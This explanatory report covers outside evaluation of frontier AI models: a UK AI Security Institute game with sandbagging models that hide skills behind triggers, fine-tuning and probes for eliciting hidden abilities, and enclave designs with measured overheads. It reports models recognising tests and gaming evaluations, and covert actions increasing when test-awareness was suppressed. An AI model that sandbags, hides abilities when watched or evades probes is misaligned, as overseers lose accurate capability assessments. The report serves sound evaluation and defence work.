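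In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported a harder test, a game between a red team and a blue team. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines "sandbagging" as a model concealing what it can do. The red team prepared five models, two of which imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises with tools. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The blue team, which did not know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to examine them without training them, then another 80 in which it could fine-tune them.

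Prompting gave the blue team mostly misleading results. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including some that should not have helped, such as Bible verses. Cedar's scores rose less than those of two honest models, and irrelevant prompts sometimes improved honest models' scores as much as sensible prompts did. Oak gained 8 percentage points on the hacking exercises, but the gain was hard to interpret because there were so many false alarms elsewhere.

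Fine-tuning on a single demonstration worked much better. For each task, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem correctly, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version with the highest score. After this, Cedar always scored higher than it did with its own password. The blue team ran out of time to do the same for Oak's hacking exercises, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

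Training the models not to refuse harmful requests recovered none of the hidden ability, and most scores fell. An evaluator who gets a model without refusals but isn't allowed to fine-tune it could therefore miss a great deal. For Oak, the demonstration also had to match the task. Training it on other tasks did almost nothing for its hacking score, whereas training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. To unlock a model like Oak, an evaluator needs a correct example of the task it is worried about. That is also the kind of data it would least want to give a developer.

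The game may make fine-tuning look more reliable than it is. Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may more easily bring out the full ability of a model with a trained-in trigger than of one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal. The second kind might perform well whenever it seemed to be in training and keep hiding its ability elsewhere. Both underperforming models also came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and all the tasks had clear right answers.

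### Teaching or revealing

The honest models also improved. One demonstration raised two of their scores by 10 points each, one on graduate-level science questions and the other on reasoning problems. Oak's 35-point gain was also much larger than the 13 points its password restored. Some of the difference may have been ordinary ability that no earlier prompt had brought out, but the demonstration may also have taught Oak something, such as a better way to use its tools.

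A developer could therefore object that the higher score partly reflects the evaluator's training data, and that fine-tuning might have created the ability rather than revealed it. The accuracy figures can't settle this because, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a model can get the same score before training whether an ability is hidden or absent, and the score can improve with more data in either case.

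The type of training also doesn't settle whether fine-tuning created a capability or elicited an existing one. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more common.

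How much the objection matters depends on what an attacker can do. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so for gpt-oss it made little difference whether OpenAI had revealed a skill or taught it, as long as a realistic attacker could have done the same. The difference matters more for a closed model, because people who can only send prompts might find one that brings out a hidden skill, but they can't use a skill that has to be taught by changing the weights. Someone who stole the weights could teach the model a new skill or bring out a hidden one, but Donoway and colleagues expect that bringing out a hidden skill would take much less data and computing.

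One reply to the objection is that fine-tuning can work by training very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95%. It is hard to see how a hundred parameters could hold a complex new skill.

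Donoway and colleagues measure the amount learned in bits, with a quantity they call excess description length:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

The sum runs over n training examples. Before training on each one, the model uses its current weights θᵢ₋₁ to predict the answer yᵢ to the question xᵢ. The loss ℓ is the number of bits needed to correct that prediction, which is smaller the more probability the model gave to the right answer. L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss, also in bits, on new examples. The difference measures what the model learned from the training data that also helps it with new questions.

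Suppose a model starts out guessing on 100 yes-or-no questions, so that each answer initially takes one bit to encode. If the first example shows the model what to do, and it gets everything right from then on, the total is 1 bit and so is the EDL. If another model improves gradually, averaging half a bit per answer, the EDL is 50 bits. The two models start and finish with the same accuracy, but the first looks much more like one that already had the skill. In experiments on several families of models, *Bits That Count* found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

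Improvement after a small amount of training doesn't prove that a model already had the ability. In the auditing game, one demonstration brought most of the models close to a perfect record at tic-tac-toe. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves it had seen. The model had learned something new from one example, but only how to beat that particular opponent.

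Evaluators can guard against this by testing on tasks that differ from the training examples, as OpenAI did with its professional hacking challenges. The small gain on those was within the margin of error, so the training had neither taught nor revealed much. Evaluators can also run controls, for example by giving the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the skill rather than revealing it. Taylor and colleagues had an honest reference model for this purpose, and its gains made them less confident about what a rise in score meant.

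For a dangerous-capability test, the most useful results to publish would probably be the scores before and after training, along with how much data and computing the training took, so that readers could judge which attackers could do the same. Even inside an enclave, a program could calculate the EDL and release that single number without revealing any examples, because both of its terms come from the training record and a held-out test. The formula applies to supervised fine-tuning, though, so a campaign based on reinforcement learning would need another measure.

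### What the campaign would need from an enclave

OpenAI had the weights, the data, the training system and the staff in one company. If an outside evaluator wanted to run a similar campaign on a closed model, it would bring its own data and expertise, while the developer would still want to protect the weights. Charnock and colleagues add a further worry, that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model may learn how to get around its safeguards, and that this knowledge could help attackers if it leaked. An enclave for such a campaign would have to accommodate:

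- Secret training data. The evaluator's examples would have to reach the training program without the model owner seeing them. The trained weights would also need protection from both sides, since they would combine the owner's model with whatever it had absorbed from the evaluator's data.
- The owner's training code. OpenAI used its best in-house reinforcement learning system. An evaluator looking for the worst case would want to use the same system, but the owner would not want the evaluator to read it.
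- Reward functions. For a hacking exercise, a program can simply check whether the model found the hidden string. Open-ended biology answers need a detailed marking scheme, and OpenAI used another language model to apply one in its tests. The marking scheme gives away much of the test, and the grading model would take up room in the enclave.
- Live tools. The biology model learned with a web browser, and every search would be egress that might reveal the subject of the test. OpenAI also had to block websites that contained the answers, and revised its list for the hacking challenges several times.
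- Many checkpoints. Testers save copies of the model during training and test them to decide when to stop. At OpenAI's 16 attempts on each of more than 100 challenges, a full test of one copy takes over 1,600 runs.
- Staff who watch the run. In the biology tests, a classifier flagged attempts in which the model might have cheated with the browser, and people reviewed every one. The team also chose new training data after seeing where the model was weak. Before such a campaign ran in an enclave, the two sides would have to agree on who could read the transcripts and change the training.

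## Fine-tuning inside an enclave: the Silo system and measured costs

Of these needs, keeping training data secret is the closest to being met. Workshop Labs, an AI start-up, has a service called Silo through which it fine-tunes very large open-weight models for customers without seeing their data. Silo runs on enclaves from Tinfoil, a confidential computing company. The models it can train include Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

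### How Silo keeps the data private

*Introducing Tinfoil Containers* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes the arrangement, in which customers encrypt their training data and send it into an enclave where the model is both fine-tuned and later used. The enclave is a virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, with up to eight Nvidia GPUs attached. Workshop Labs cannot log in to it remotely. A public log records each software release, and the customer's program checks the enclave's attestation against that log every time it connects. If the two differ, the connection fails.

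Tinfoil writes that the tuned weights never leave the enclave, which can only be true of the unencrypted weights. The enclave's memory key disappears at shutdown, so a customer who wants to use the model again later needs an encrypted copy of the adapter in ordinary storage and a key that only an approved enclave can get. Whoever holds that key effectively controls the model, and Tinfoil does not say in its post who that is.

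*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a system that runs a finished adapter on a public base model. It does no training and uses an Intel processor without a GPU. The adapter sits encrypted in the cloud, and its owner keeps the key. The owner and the user each open a connection to the enclave and check that the attestation is valid and covers that connection's encryption key, so that nobody can pass on a genuine report from another machine. The owner sends the adapter's key and the user sends a prompt only after these checks.

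On real hardware, the system rejected altered software and altered start-up settings before any secrets were released. Over 400 dialogues, it produced exactly the same tokens as the model run directly in the same enclave. It took 0.94% longer, but because both versions ran inside an enclave, this figure measures only the overhead of the protective wrapper. The cloud platform reported that its security components were out of date, so Li and colleagues had to relax their own policy to use it. An evaluator renting enclaves could face the same choice.

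Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers it cannot read, could protect the training data without trusted hardware, but it is far too slow. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), one training step on 16 tokens took 3,458 seconds, or 216 seconds per token. At that rate, 100,000 tokens would take about 250 days. The test used a laptop GPU, and more machines would help, but the model had only a billion parameters, and a larger one would take longer.

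### Why training slows down

Calculations on the GPU itself run at almost full speed inside an enclave. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on an Nvidia B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. They work for Phala, which sells confidential computing.

The delay comes from traffic between the processor and the GPU. Normally the GPU reads the processor's memory directly. In confidential mode it can't, so the processor encrypts the data and copies it to a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Results go back the same way. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured the slowdown on a B300. The usual fast route for bulk data dropped from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11. Launching one calculation on the GPU took 26 microseconds instead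 of 7.4, and a training step can involve thousands of these launches.

Large models also need several GPUs, and each exchange between two of them takes about 10 to 15 microseconds longer in confidential mode. The B300 encrypts this traffic, while the older H200 leaves it unencrypted and relies on isolating the GPUs as a group. That difference probably matters more than speed to a model owner worried about someone with physical access to the machine. But Yin and Wang point out that on the B300, the host runs the software that sets up the links between GPUs, and the enclave's user can't verify that software.

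Verma and Drean of Tinfoil published these training results in June 2026. The last column shows how long a ten-hour job would take based on them.

| Model | GPUs | Method | Throughput lost | A 10-hour job takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 | LoRA | 32.3% | 14.8 hours |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 12.2 hours |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 | LoRA | 29.7% | 14.2 hours |
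| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 12.7 hours |

LoRA loses a larger share of its speed because it does less calculation per step but needs nearly as much coordination. It still runs the whole model forwards and sends the error back through the layers, but it skips the updates to the frozen weights. If a step normally takes c seconds and confidential mode adds k seconds, training keeps c/(c + k) of its speed. Suppose the enclave adds 2 seconds to each step. Full fine-tuning at 9 seconds a step would keep 9/11 of its speed, or 82%, while LoRA at 4.2 seconds would keep only 68%. These step times are invented, but they reproduce the Gemma results. The percentages are a poor guide to which method to use, since the LoRA step is still much faster (6.2 seconds against 11).

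LoRA may be the only option for the largest models. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the training program stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights. A trillion-parameter model would need about 16 terabytes, and eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes in total. LoRA needs most of this extra data only for the adapter, so a frozen trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would fit.

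The measurements are fairly limited. For each row, Verma and Drean did one run with confidential mode on and one with it off, and took the median speed, usually over 80 to 100 steps. A difference of a few points between rows could be noise. The two models also ran on different GPUs, so differences between their results could come from the model or the hardware. Tinfoil has an interest in reporting low overhead, but these figures are not especially flattering to its product.

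The figures also don't cover reinforcement learning, the main method in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating attempts, and confidential mode can slow generation more than training. On eight B300s running Kimi K2.6, a common serving program took 118% longer per token in confidential mode when it handled one short request at a time, and 49% longer with 32 long ones. Serving software that Nvidia had adapted to confidential mode reduced the slowdown to as little as 1% in some tests. The slowdown for a reinforcement-learning campaign inside an enclave would therefore depend heavily on the serving software.

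### Starting a fresh enclave

Each time the two sides approve a changed program, they may need to start a new enclave, check it and load the model again. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system for running AI work across protected processors and GPUs, in which this check, called attestation, took an average of about 1.18 seconds over 100 trials. It would probably take a little longer in practice, because the test ran the verifier on the same machine and left out one signature check. The researchers skipped that check because their Intel processor was a pre-production model.

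*EnclaveX* lists fine-tuning among the work that needs protection, but its experiments cover only inference, with Llama 3.1 8B on one H200. The overhead in tokens per second was 35% to 63%, and was larger at small batch sizes. The system mainly adds protection from the administrators of Kubernetes, a program that manages software across many machines. Without this protection, they can access a virtual machine even when its memory is encrypted. A fine-tuning service that used Kubernetes without it could keep the training data from the cloud provider but still expose it to the service's own staff.

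Loading the model takes longer than checking the enclave. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load gpt-oss-120b into a confidential B300 with standard software, and 8.4 seconds after rewriting the loader to send data through several protected channels at once. Each figure comes from a single run. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports that, outside enclaves, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters take about 50 seconds to start, and those with more than 400 billion take about 300 seconds. Those times cover the whole start-up, not just loading the weights.

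The gpt-oss weights take up 59 gibibytes. At the same rates, a terabyte of weights would take about 75 minutes to load with the standard software and just over two minutes with the faster loader, or less if several GPUs loaded their shares in parallel. Five restarts in a day would take about six hours with the standard software and about ten minutes with the faster loader. Testers could avoid many restarts by getting approval for a program that keeps the base model in memory and swaps only the adapters, which are much smaller.

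### When the weights are secret too

Silo protects a customer's data, but the base model is public, so Moonshot would lose nothing if a customer's training job printed every weight of Kimi K2 Thinking. By contrast, commercial fine-tuning services such as OpenAI's let customers train closed models without receiving the weights, but the provider handles the customers' data. Thinking Machines' Tinker works similarly but gives users more control over the training algorithm. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* suggests that AI companies could use such interfaces to keep weights away from their own researchers.

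A sealed evaluation would have to combine the two kinds of protection. There seems to be no public account of an outside evaluator fine-tuning a proprietary model inside an enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an enclave that takes weights from a lab and a test from an auditor, but its demonstration used an open-weight model and no fine-tuning.

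In the closest research, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for checking whether a provider has fine-tuned a model as agreed. The provider first publishes a hash of the base model, then trains on ordinary machines outside any enclave. During training, it saves the state of the calculation at regular intervals and sends the client hashes of these states. Afterwards the client picks random blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. An enclave on the provider's side recalculates those blocks and reports whether they match, so the client never sees the weights.

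This check can miss small amounts of cheating. Sixty random checks would catch a provider that cheated on 5% of the blocks about 95% of the time, but would catch one that cheated on one block in a thousand only 6% of the time. Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on open models. They chose spot checks because they considered it impractical to train a large model entirely inside an enclave, although Tinfoil's runs show that a protected machine with eight GPUs can now handle 70 billion parameters. The bigger problem for an evaluator is that the provider can read the training data. AFTUNE could show that the provider had trained honestly on a set of biology questions, but the provider would have seen the questions.

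### A sealed job, step by step

So no one has demonstrated the whole sequence, but we can infer from the separate parts how a sealed job would run and what each step would reveal.

The evaluator checks the attestation, then sends encrypted training examples and releases the key. The program inside the enclave tokenizes the text, so the evaluator doesn't need the model's tokenizer and the owner doesn't see the text. The machine's operator can still see the size of the encrypted file and the length of the job. A small file and a twenty-minute run, for example, suggest a few hundred short examples. To hide how much data it used, the evaluator could pad the file to a standard size and book sessions of fixed length. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time to use an enclave, which is easy for a half-hour rehearsal but awkward for an overnight training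 run.

The evaluator then has to choose which layers to train and with what settings, without knowing the architecture. Ordinary training software would reveal the architecture almost immediately. A rank-r adapter on a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs has r(d_in + d_out) parameters, and training programs usually print the total. A rank-1 adapter on a single square matrix of width 4,096 has 8,192 parameters, so halving the total gives the width. Dividing the total for the same adapter on every layer by the total for one layer gives the number of layers. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

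The owner could instead offer named presets, such as "attention layers, low rank" or "all layers, high rank", and have the program translate them into actual settings. The program would also have to hide parameter counts, memory use and raw error messages, since a run that fails for lack of memory at one batch size but not at the next smaller one roughly reveals the model's size. It could show progress as a percentage, because the time per step is another clue to the size.

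The owner writes the presets, and if they set the learning rate too low, training will barely change the model and the result will look like evidence that the model is safe. The evaluator could guard against this by first teaching the model something harmless that it can't already know, such as an invented notation for chess moves. If the model's score on that doesn't rise, the training isn't working. Both sides could also approve a grid of settings in advance. For example, three ranks and four learning rates would make twelve runs, and the program would keep the one that did best on a validation set. This would take twelve times the computing of a single run but require no further review.

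During training, the evaluator needs the loss curve, which shows how well the model predicts the training answers after each step. The curve is too small to carry the weights out. A loss between 0 and 10, rounded to two decimal places, has about a thousand possible values, or 10 bits. A thousand steps come to 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, while the weights may fill a terabyte. But the loss on a single chosen example reveals the probability that the model gave to that text, so it can expose the architecture as word probabilities can. Releasing only averages over large batches would be safer. The owner's engineers would also find the curve useful, but it would tell them something about the data, because the loss often drops each time training starts another pass through the examples, which shows how many there are.

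After training, the enclave would run the same held-out tasks on the original and tuned models and return both scores. Letting the evaluator read the answers as well would be riskier for the owner than with an ordinary model, because a dishonest evaluator could have trained the tuned model to recite its hidden instructions or passages from its original training data. Li and colleagues do not defend against copying a model through its outputs, and an enclave does not prevent it. The only way to limit such leaks would be to restrict the amount and kind of text that the program releases.

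Li and colleagues also distinguish loading the right adapter from using it. LoRA normally starts with one of its two matrices set to zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. An adapter that the program has failed to attach also changes nothing. In either case the two scores are about the same, and the evaluator might conclude that fine-tuning had found no hidden ability. The program could prevent this by reporting one extra bit that indicates whether the adapter changed the model's outputs.

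### Debugging a run that nobody can watch

Fine-tuning often goes wrong at first, and engineers usually find the fault by looking at the data, the model's answers and the error messages together. In a sealed job, the evaluator knows the data and the owner knows the model, and every detail they exchange while debugging gives away part of a secret. The program would have to supply a few signals that help with diagnosis but reveal little. Some plausible signals follow.

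| What the evaluator sees | Likely causes | A signal that gives little away |
|---|---|---|
| The loss stays flat | Adapter not attached, learning rate too low | Whether the adapter's weights have changed |
| The loss suddenly becomes invalid | Learning rate too high, faulty example | Position of the latest batch in the evaluator's own file |
| The loss falls but test scores don't rise | Memorised examples, training on the wrong part of the text | Average loss on held-out examples |
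| Test scores fall | Damage to general ability, broken answer format | Share of answers the grader could not read |

The evaluator could rehearse the run by training an open-weight model, and the owner could rehearse it with made-up examples. Tinfoil's debug mode, which allows troubleshooting in a separate enclave, would suit this rehearsal. That enclave should hold only mock assets, because engineers can look inside it and would see real ones. Li and colleagues' system checks that debugging is off before anyone releases a secret.

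An evaluator can't use rehearsal to find the best learning rate for a model they have never trained, or to learn how that model will react to a particular set of demonstrations. Both require repeated runs on the real weights. In November 2026 Tinfoil announced Bunkers, enclaves for experiments and interactive work. These may make repeated runs more convenient, but they would not determine what a tester is allowed to see when someone else owns the model.

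### Who keeps the adapter

At the end of the job, the adapter holds secrets from both sides. Someone who could run the tuned model might get it to repeat some of the evaluator's examples.

If the evaluator kept the adapter, it would learn the number and width of the model's layers from the file alone. The file would be useless without the base model, but a thief who later stole the base weights could use it to skip the work of making the model dangerous. If the model's owner kept the adapter, the owner could study what the evaluator had trained for and prepare the next model for the same test. The owner could also use it to test safeguards, since a model that has become better at hacking is useful for that. Anthropic and Pattern Labs note in their paper on confidential inference that ownership can change when someone fine-tunes a base model on proprietary data. A contract for a sealed evaluation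 would have to settle beforehand who owns the adapter.

Full fine-tuning makes the question harder because it changes the owner's weights throughout. There is no small file to hand over or delete, and the evaluator could never keep the result.

The simplest rule is to destroy the adapter. If the approved program cannot write the adapter out in readable form, attestation that this program ran is good evidence that no readable copy left the enclave. Shutting down the enclave erases the copy in memory. Long runs usually save encrypted checkpoints in case of a crash, so the parties must also destroy the key that decrypts them.

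Once the adapter is destroyed, nobody can re-examine the fine-tuned model if the owner disputes the score. Retraining on the same data may not produce exactly the same weights, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time and the rounding errors build up. AFTUNE allows for these small differences when it compares its recalculated blocks. The parties could instead store the adapter for a few months under two keys, one held by each side, so that neither could open it alone. A repeat test would need both keys and a new enclave running a program that both sides had approved.

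## Reading and steering a model's internals: the Pour Demain design

Fine-tuning can bring out a hidden ability by changing the model. Evaluators can also study the calculations inside a model as it runs, or alter them temporarily, without training it. For this they need to be able to read the model's activations and gradients and steer the model, as well as see its text.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads and adds to a long list of numbers for the token, called the residual stream. These numbers are among the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to detect a concept, such as "this is a test". To build this probe, an evaluator could run the model on obvious tests and on similar prompts from ordinary use, average the activations for each group, and subtract the ordinary-use average from the test average to get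 a direction w. For a new prompt with activations h, the score w · h is high if the activations resemble those from the tests.

Such probes can reveal that a model recognises a test even when its reasoning does not mention it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites a study of Claude Mythos Preview in which Anthropic combined probes with a tool that translates activations into words. The study found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. This matters for capability tests because a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, as O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*.

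Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. If v is the direction for "this is a test", the evaluator replaces the activations h with h + αv, where a negative α suppresses the model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model solves few hacking exercises because it has recognised them as a test. If suppressing that recognition raises its score, the evaluator has found an ability that the first score did not reflect.

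There is better evidence that steering can reveal a model's hidden behaviour than its hidden abilities. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic suppressed directions related to test awareness in two models and saw some kinds of misaligned behaviour increase. In a related experiment on OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the model's written reasoning instead of its activations. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. But activation steering failed to unlock the password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*, so failing to find an ability through steering is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

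Gradients measure how a small change in the input would change the output. They may help expose a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently, as Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. Oak, which hid its hacking skill in the UK institute's auditing game, had such a trigger. To look for one, an evaluator could put filler tokens in the prompt and calculate the gradient g of the probability that the model gives to a correct solution. Replacing a token whose numerical representation is e with one represented by e′ should change that probability by about g · (e′ − e). The evaluator makes the most promising replacement and repeats the process. This estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the search could easily miss a long password.

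### An interface and a controlled exit

Alejandro Tlaie developed a design for this kind of testing at Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, before moving to OpenMined in September 2026. His 2025 paper with Jimmy Farrell had argued for access to more than text and examined the security risks of giving outsiders that access remotely. They doubted at the time that enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

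The newer design, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, does rely on enclaves. It is meant for problems that text alone can't reliably reveal, such as suppressed capabilities and dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried but failed to remove. Inside the enclave, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator's program analytical signals but not the model's parameters. A separate pipeline controls what leaves the enclave, to limit how much it could reveal about the model.

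McCann-Sayles and Verma, who worked with Pour Demain on a test of the idea, list the signals as activations, steering, gradients for the input, and expert routing. Expert routing applies to models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A record of which experts the model uses might show, for example, that a chemistry question goes to different experts when it contains a password.

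The design has three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part. Any arrangement has to specify who runs the machines and who approves what leaves them. If the developer runs the machines, the evaluator has to trust the developer, as AVERI had to trust Google. If an independent host runs them, the developer has to place more trust in others. Different organisations can fill the two roles, so a regulator could approve what leaves a machine that the developer runs.

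### One request, from prompt to result

Inside the model server, the June test used vLLM-Lens, an open-source plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute for vLLM, a common program for running language models. An evaluator might want to know how often a model treats a set of hacking exercises as a test. In an enclave built to the Pour Demain design, the request could go as follows.

1. After the usual attestation check, the weights go into the enclave along with the exercises and the evaluator's program, which applies a probe.
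2. The evaluator's program passes an exercise to the model server and names the layers whose residual stream it wants. In Cooney's documentation for *vLLM-lens*, this takes one extra setting on an ordinary request. A steering request also includes a direction, its strength, and the layers and tokens to change. The interface checks that the agreed rules allow the request.
3. The server processes tokens from several requests together. The plug-in reads the server's record of where each request begins and ends, so that it copies or steers only the right tokens. If the model is split across several GPUs, each must apply the steering, but only one has to copy the activations, because the GPUs in such a group hold identical residual streams.
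4. The plug-in moves the activations into the processor's memory and compresses them without losing any detail. When the answer is complete, it discards activations for any surplus tokens and attaches the rest to the reply.
5. The evaluator's program, still inside the enclave, applies the probe and reduces the activations to a score for each exercise.
6. The egress pipeline checks the result and releases, say, the percentage of exercises that scored above an agreed threshold. The raw activations stay inside.

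The fifth step greatly reduces the amount of data. In a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes each, one token produces 16 kilobytes of activations per layer and 1.3 megabytes in total, so an answer of 1,000 tokens produces 1.3 gigabytes. If the step's output is a percentage rounded to a whole number, it fits in seven bits.

### How much slower it runs

In June 2026, Pour Demain tried vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in Tinfoil's enclaves with eight H200 GPUs. The model's size was useful because research cited in the tool's announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, found GLM-5 gaming its evaluations but did not find the same in smaller models.

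McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode slowed the instrumented GLM-5.1 by 33 to 38%, compared with about 5 to 7% for ordinary inference. However, their table gives the GLM figures in brackets, next to timings that apparently come from another model, which they do not name.

| Set-up | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Slowdown, unnamed model | Slowdown, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
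| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM taking instructions one at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vLLM with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The timings in seconds belong to the unnamed model. If this reading is right, the best figures for GLM-5.1 are 6.7% without the tool and 33.4% with it, and the 38% belongs to the other model.

The slowdown comes from how the tool copies activations. Generating one token takes hundreds of operations on the GPU. Normally vLLM records the whole sequence once, then replays it with a single instruction for each token. The tool's hooks are small pieces of Python that copy activations as each layer runs, but replaying the recording doesn't run them. So vLLM has to turn recording off, and the CPU has to send the GPU its instructions one at a time. In confidential mode, each exchange between the two takes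 longer because of the encrypted staging buffer.

The middle row of the table makes it possible to separate these causes. With the recording off and no hooks, the unnamed model was already 33.1% slower in confidential mode, so the hooks added only a few percentage points. Confidential mode added 0.049 seconds with the recording on and 0.525 seconds with it off, nearly eleven times as much. The same explanation probably holds for GLM-5.1, but there is no middle figure for that model to confirm it.

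The percentages also leave out a larger slowdown, which comes from vLLM-Lens itself. The unnamed model took 3.5 times as long with vLLM-Lens as without it outside an enclave, and 4.4 times as long in confidential mode. *vLLM-Lens* reports a slowdown of only about 20% outside an enclave, but that was for 1,000 prompts on a 30-billion-parameter model, reading a single layer. Running many prompts together spreads the time taken by each instruction over more tokens. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found the same pattern in confidential mode, where a fixed overhead per operation matters less as batches grow. Evaluators with a large set of prompts might therefore see a smaller slowdown than the table suggests, while someone working through one conversation at a time might not.

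The 5 to 7% overhead for ordinary inference isn't universal either. Asad and Grunseid measured 1 to 3% on newer GPUs with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with standard software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that two smaller models lost 17.7% and 21.1% of their throughput on a single H100. The 5 to 7% that OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) reports for a 744-billion-parameter model is a fair figure for reading the model's answers but too low for reading its activations with the current tool.

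McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the recording off only for the layers with hooks, but leave this to future work. This should help a probe that reads one layer out of eighty, but would do little for an evaluator who wants to read every layer.

Speed is unlikely to determine whether such tests happen. Outside an enclave, the institute's tool ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with GLM-5 in 5 minutes and 43 seconds, using 20 H100s. A slowdown of a third would add about two minutes. A developer's consent is harder to get. GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can already read its activations, and no developer had to decide whether to let an outsider see them. Google had to make a similar decision for the Gemini test, but AVERI received only text.

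### What the signals give away

The signals that help an evaluator most also reveal the most about the model. The length of one activation vector is the width of the model. An evaluator can learn the number of layers by requesting later and later layers until a request fails. Expert routing shows roughly how many experts there are and how many each token uses.

Activations can reveal the weights too. If part of a model computes y = Wx, where x has d numbers, then d linearly independent inputs and their outputs are enough to recover W exactly. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix X and the outputs are the matching columns of Y, then W = YX⁻¹. At a width of 8,192, that takes activations from 8,192 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article. Real layers are more complicated, and the residual stream reveals only each layer's input and output. But a thief with enough of these pairs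 could train a copy of each layer separately, which should be easier than imitating the whole model from its text. Steering would make this easier, because the thief could also choose a layer's inputs.

Gradients can reveal the weights even more directly. In the same simple case, the gradient of the first output with respect to the input is the first row of W. In a deep model, the gradient mixes the effects of many layers, so it is much harder to interpret. The Pour Demain design offers only gradients with respect to the input. Gradients with respect to the weights would be riskier, since each set has as many numbers as the model has parameters.

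The design's main protection is to let the evaluator's program work with these signals inside the enclave and to restrict and monitor what it exports. At 1.3 gigabytes per answer, the raw activations from fewer than 600 answers would take up as much space as 744 billion parameters stored at one byte each.

A dishonest evaluator could get around a limit on size by submitting a "probe" that just reads the first number in the activation vector, then another for the second number, and so on. With 8,192 harmless-looking scores, they would have the whole vector. The pipeline would have to count the scores over the whole session and restrict which probes it accepts. For example, an approved program could build the probe inside the enclave from the evaluator's labelled prompts, so that the evaluator could neither choose nor see its weights. As with the presets for fine-tuning, the evaluator could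 also ask for a layer by its relative position, such as "halfway up", instead of by number. Trask and colleagues name software that hides a model's architecture as part of the next milestone for double-blind tests.

These restrictions make mistakes harder to find. If the obvious tests in the evaluator's training set were longer than the other prompts, the probe might have learned to detect length. An evaluator would normally notice this by checking which prompts scored highest. The enclave could allow that check by ranking the prompts by score and releasing only the ranking. A ranking of 1,000 prompts contains at most about 8,500 bits, or one kilobyte, and the evaluator already has the prompts. Adding random noise to the scores would protect the owner further, but it could also hide a small effect the evaluator was looking for.

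The evaluator also needs to keep its probes secret. Apollo Research expects that it is harder to train a model to disguise its activations than its text, but an owner who obtained a probe could train the next model specifically to evade it. Whoever reviews egress for the owner should therefore see the size and type of each result, but not which concept the probe detects.

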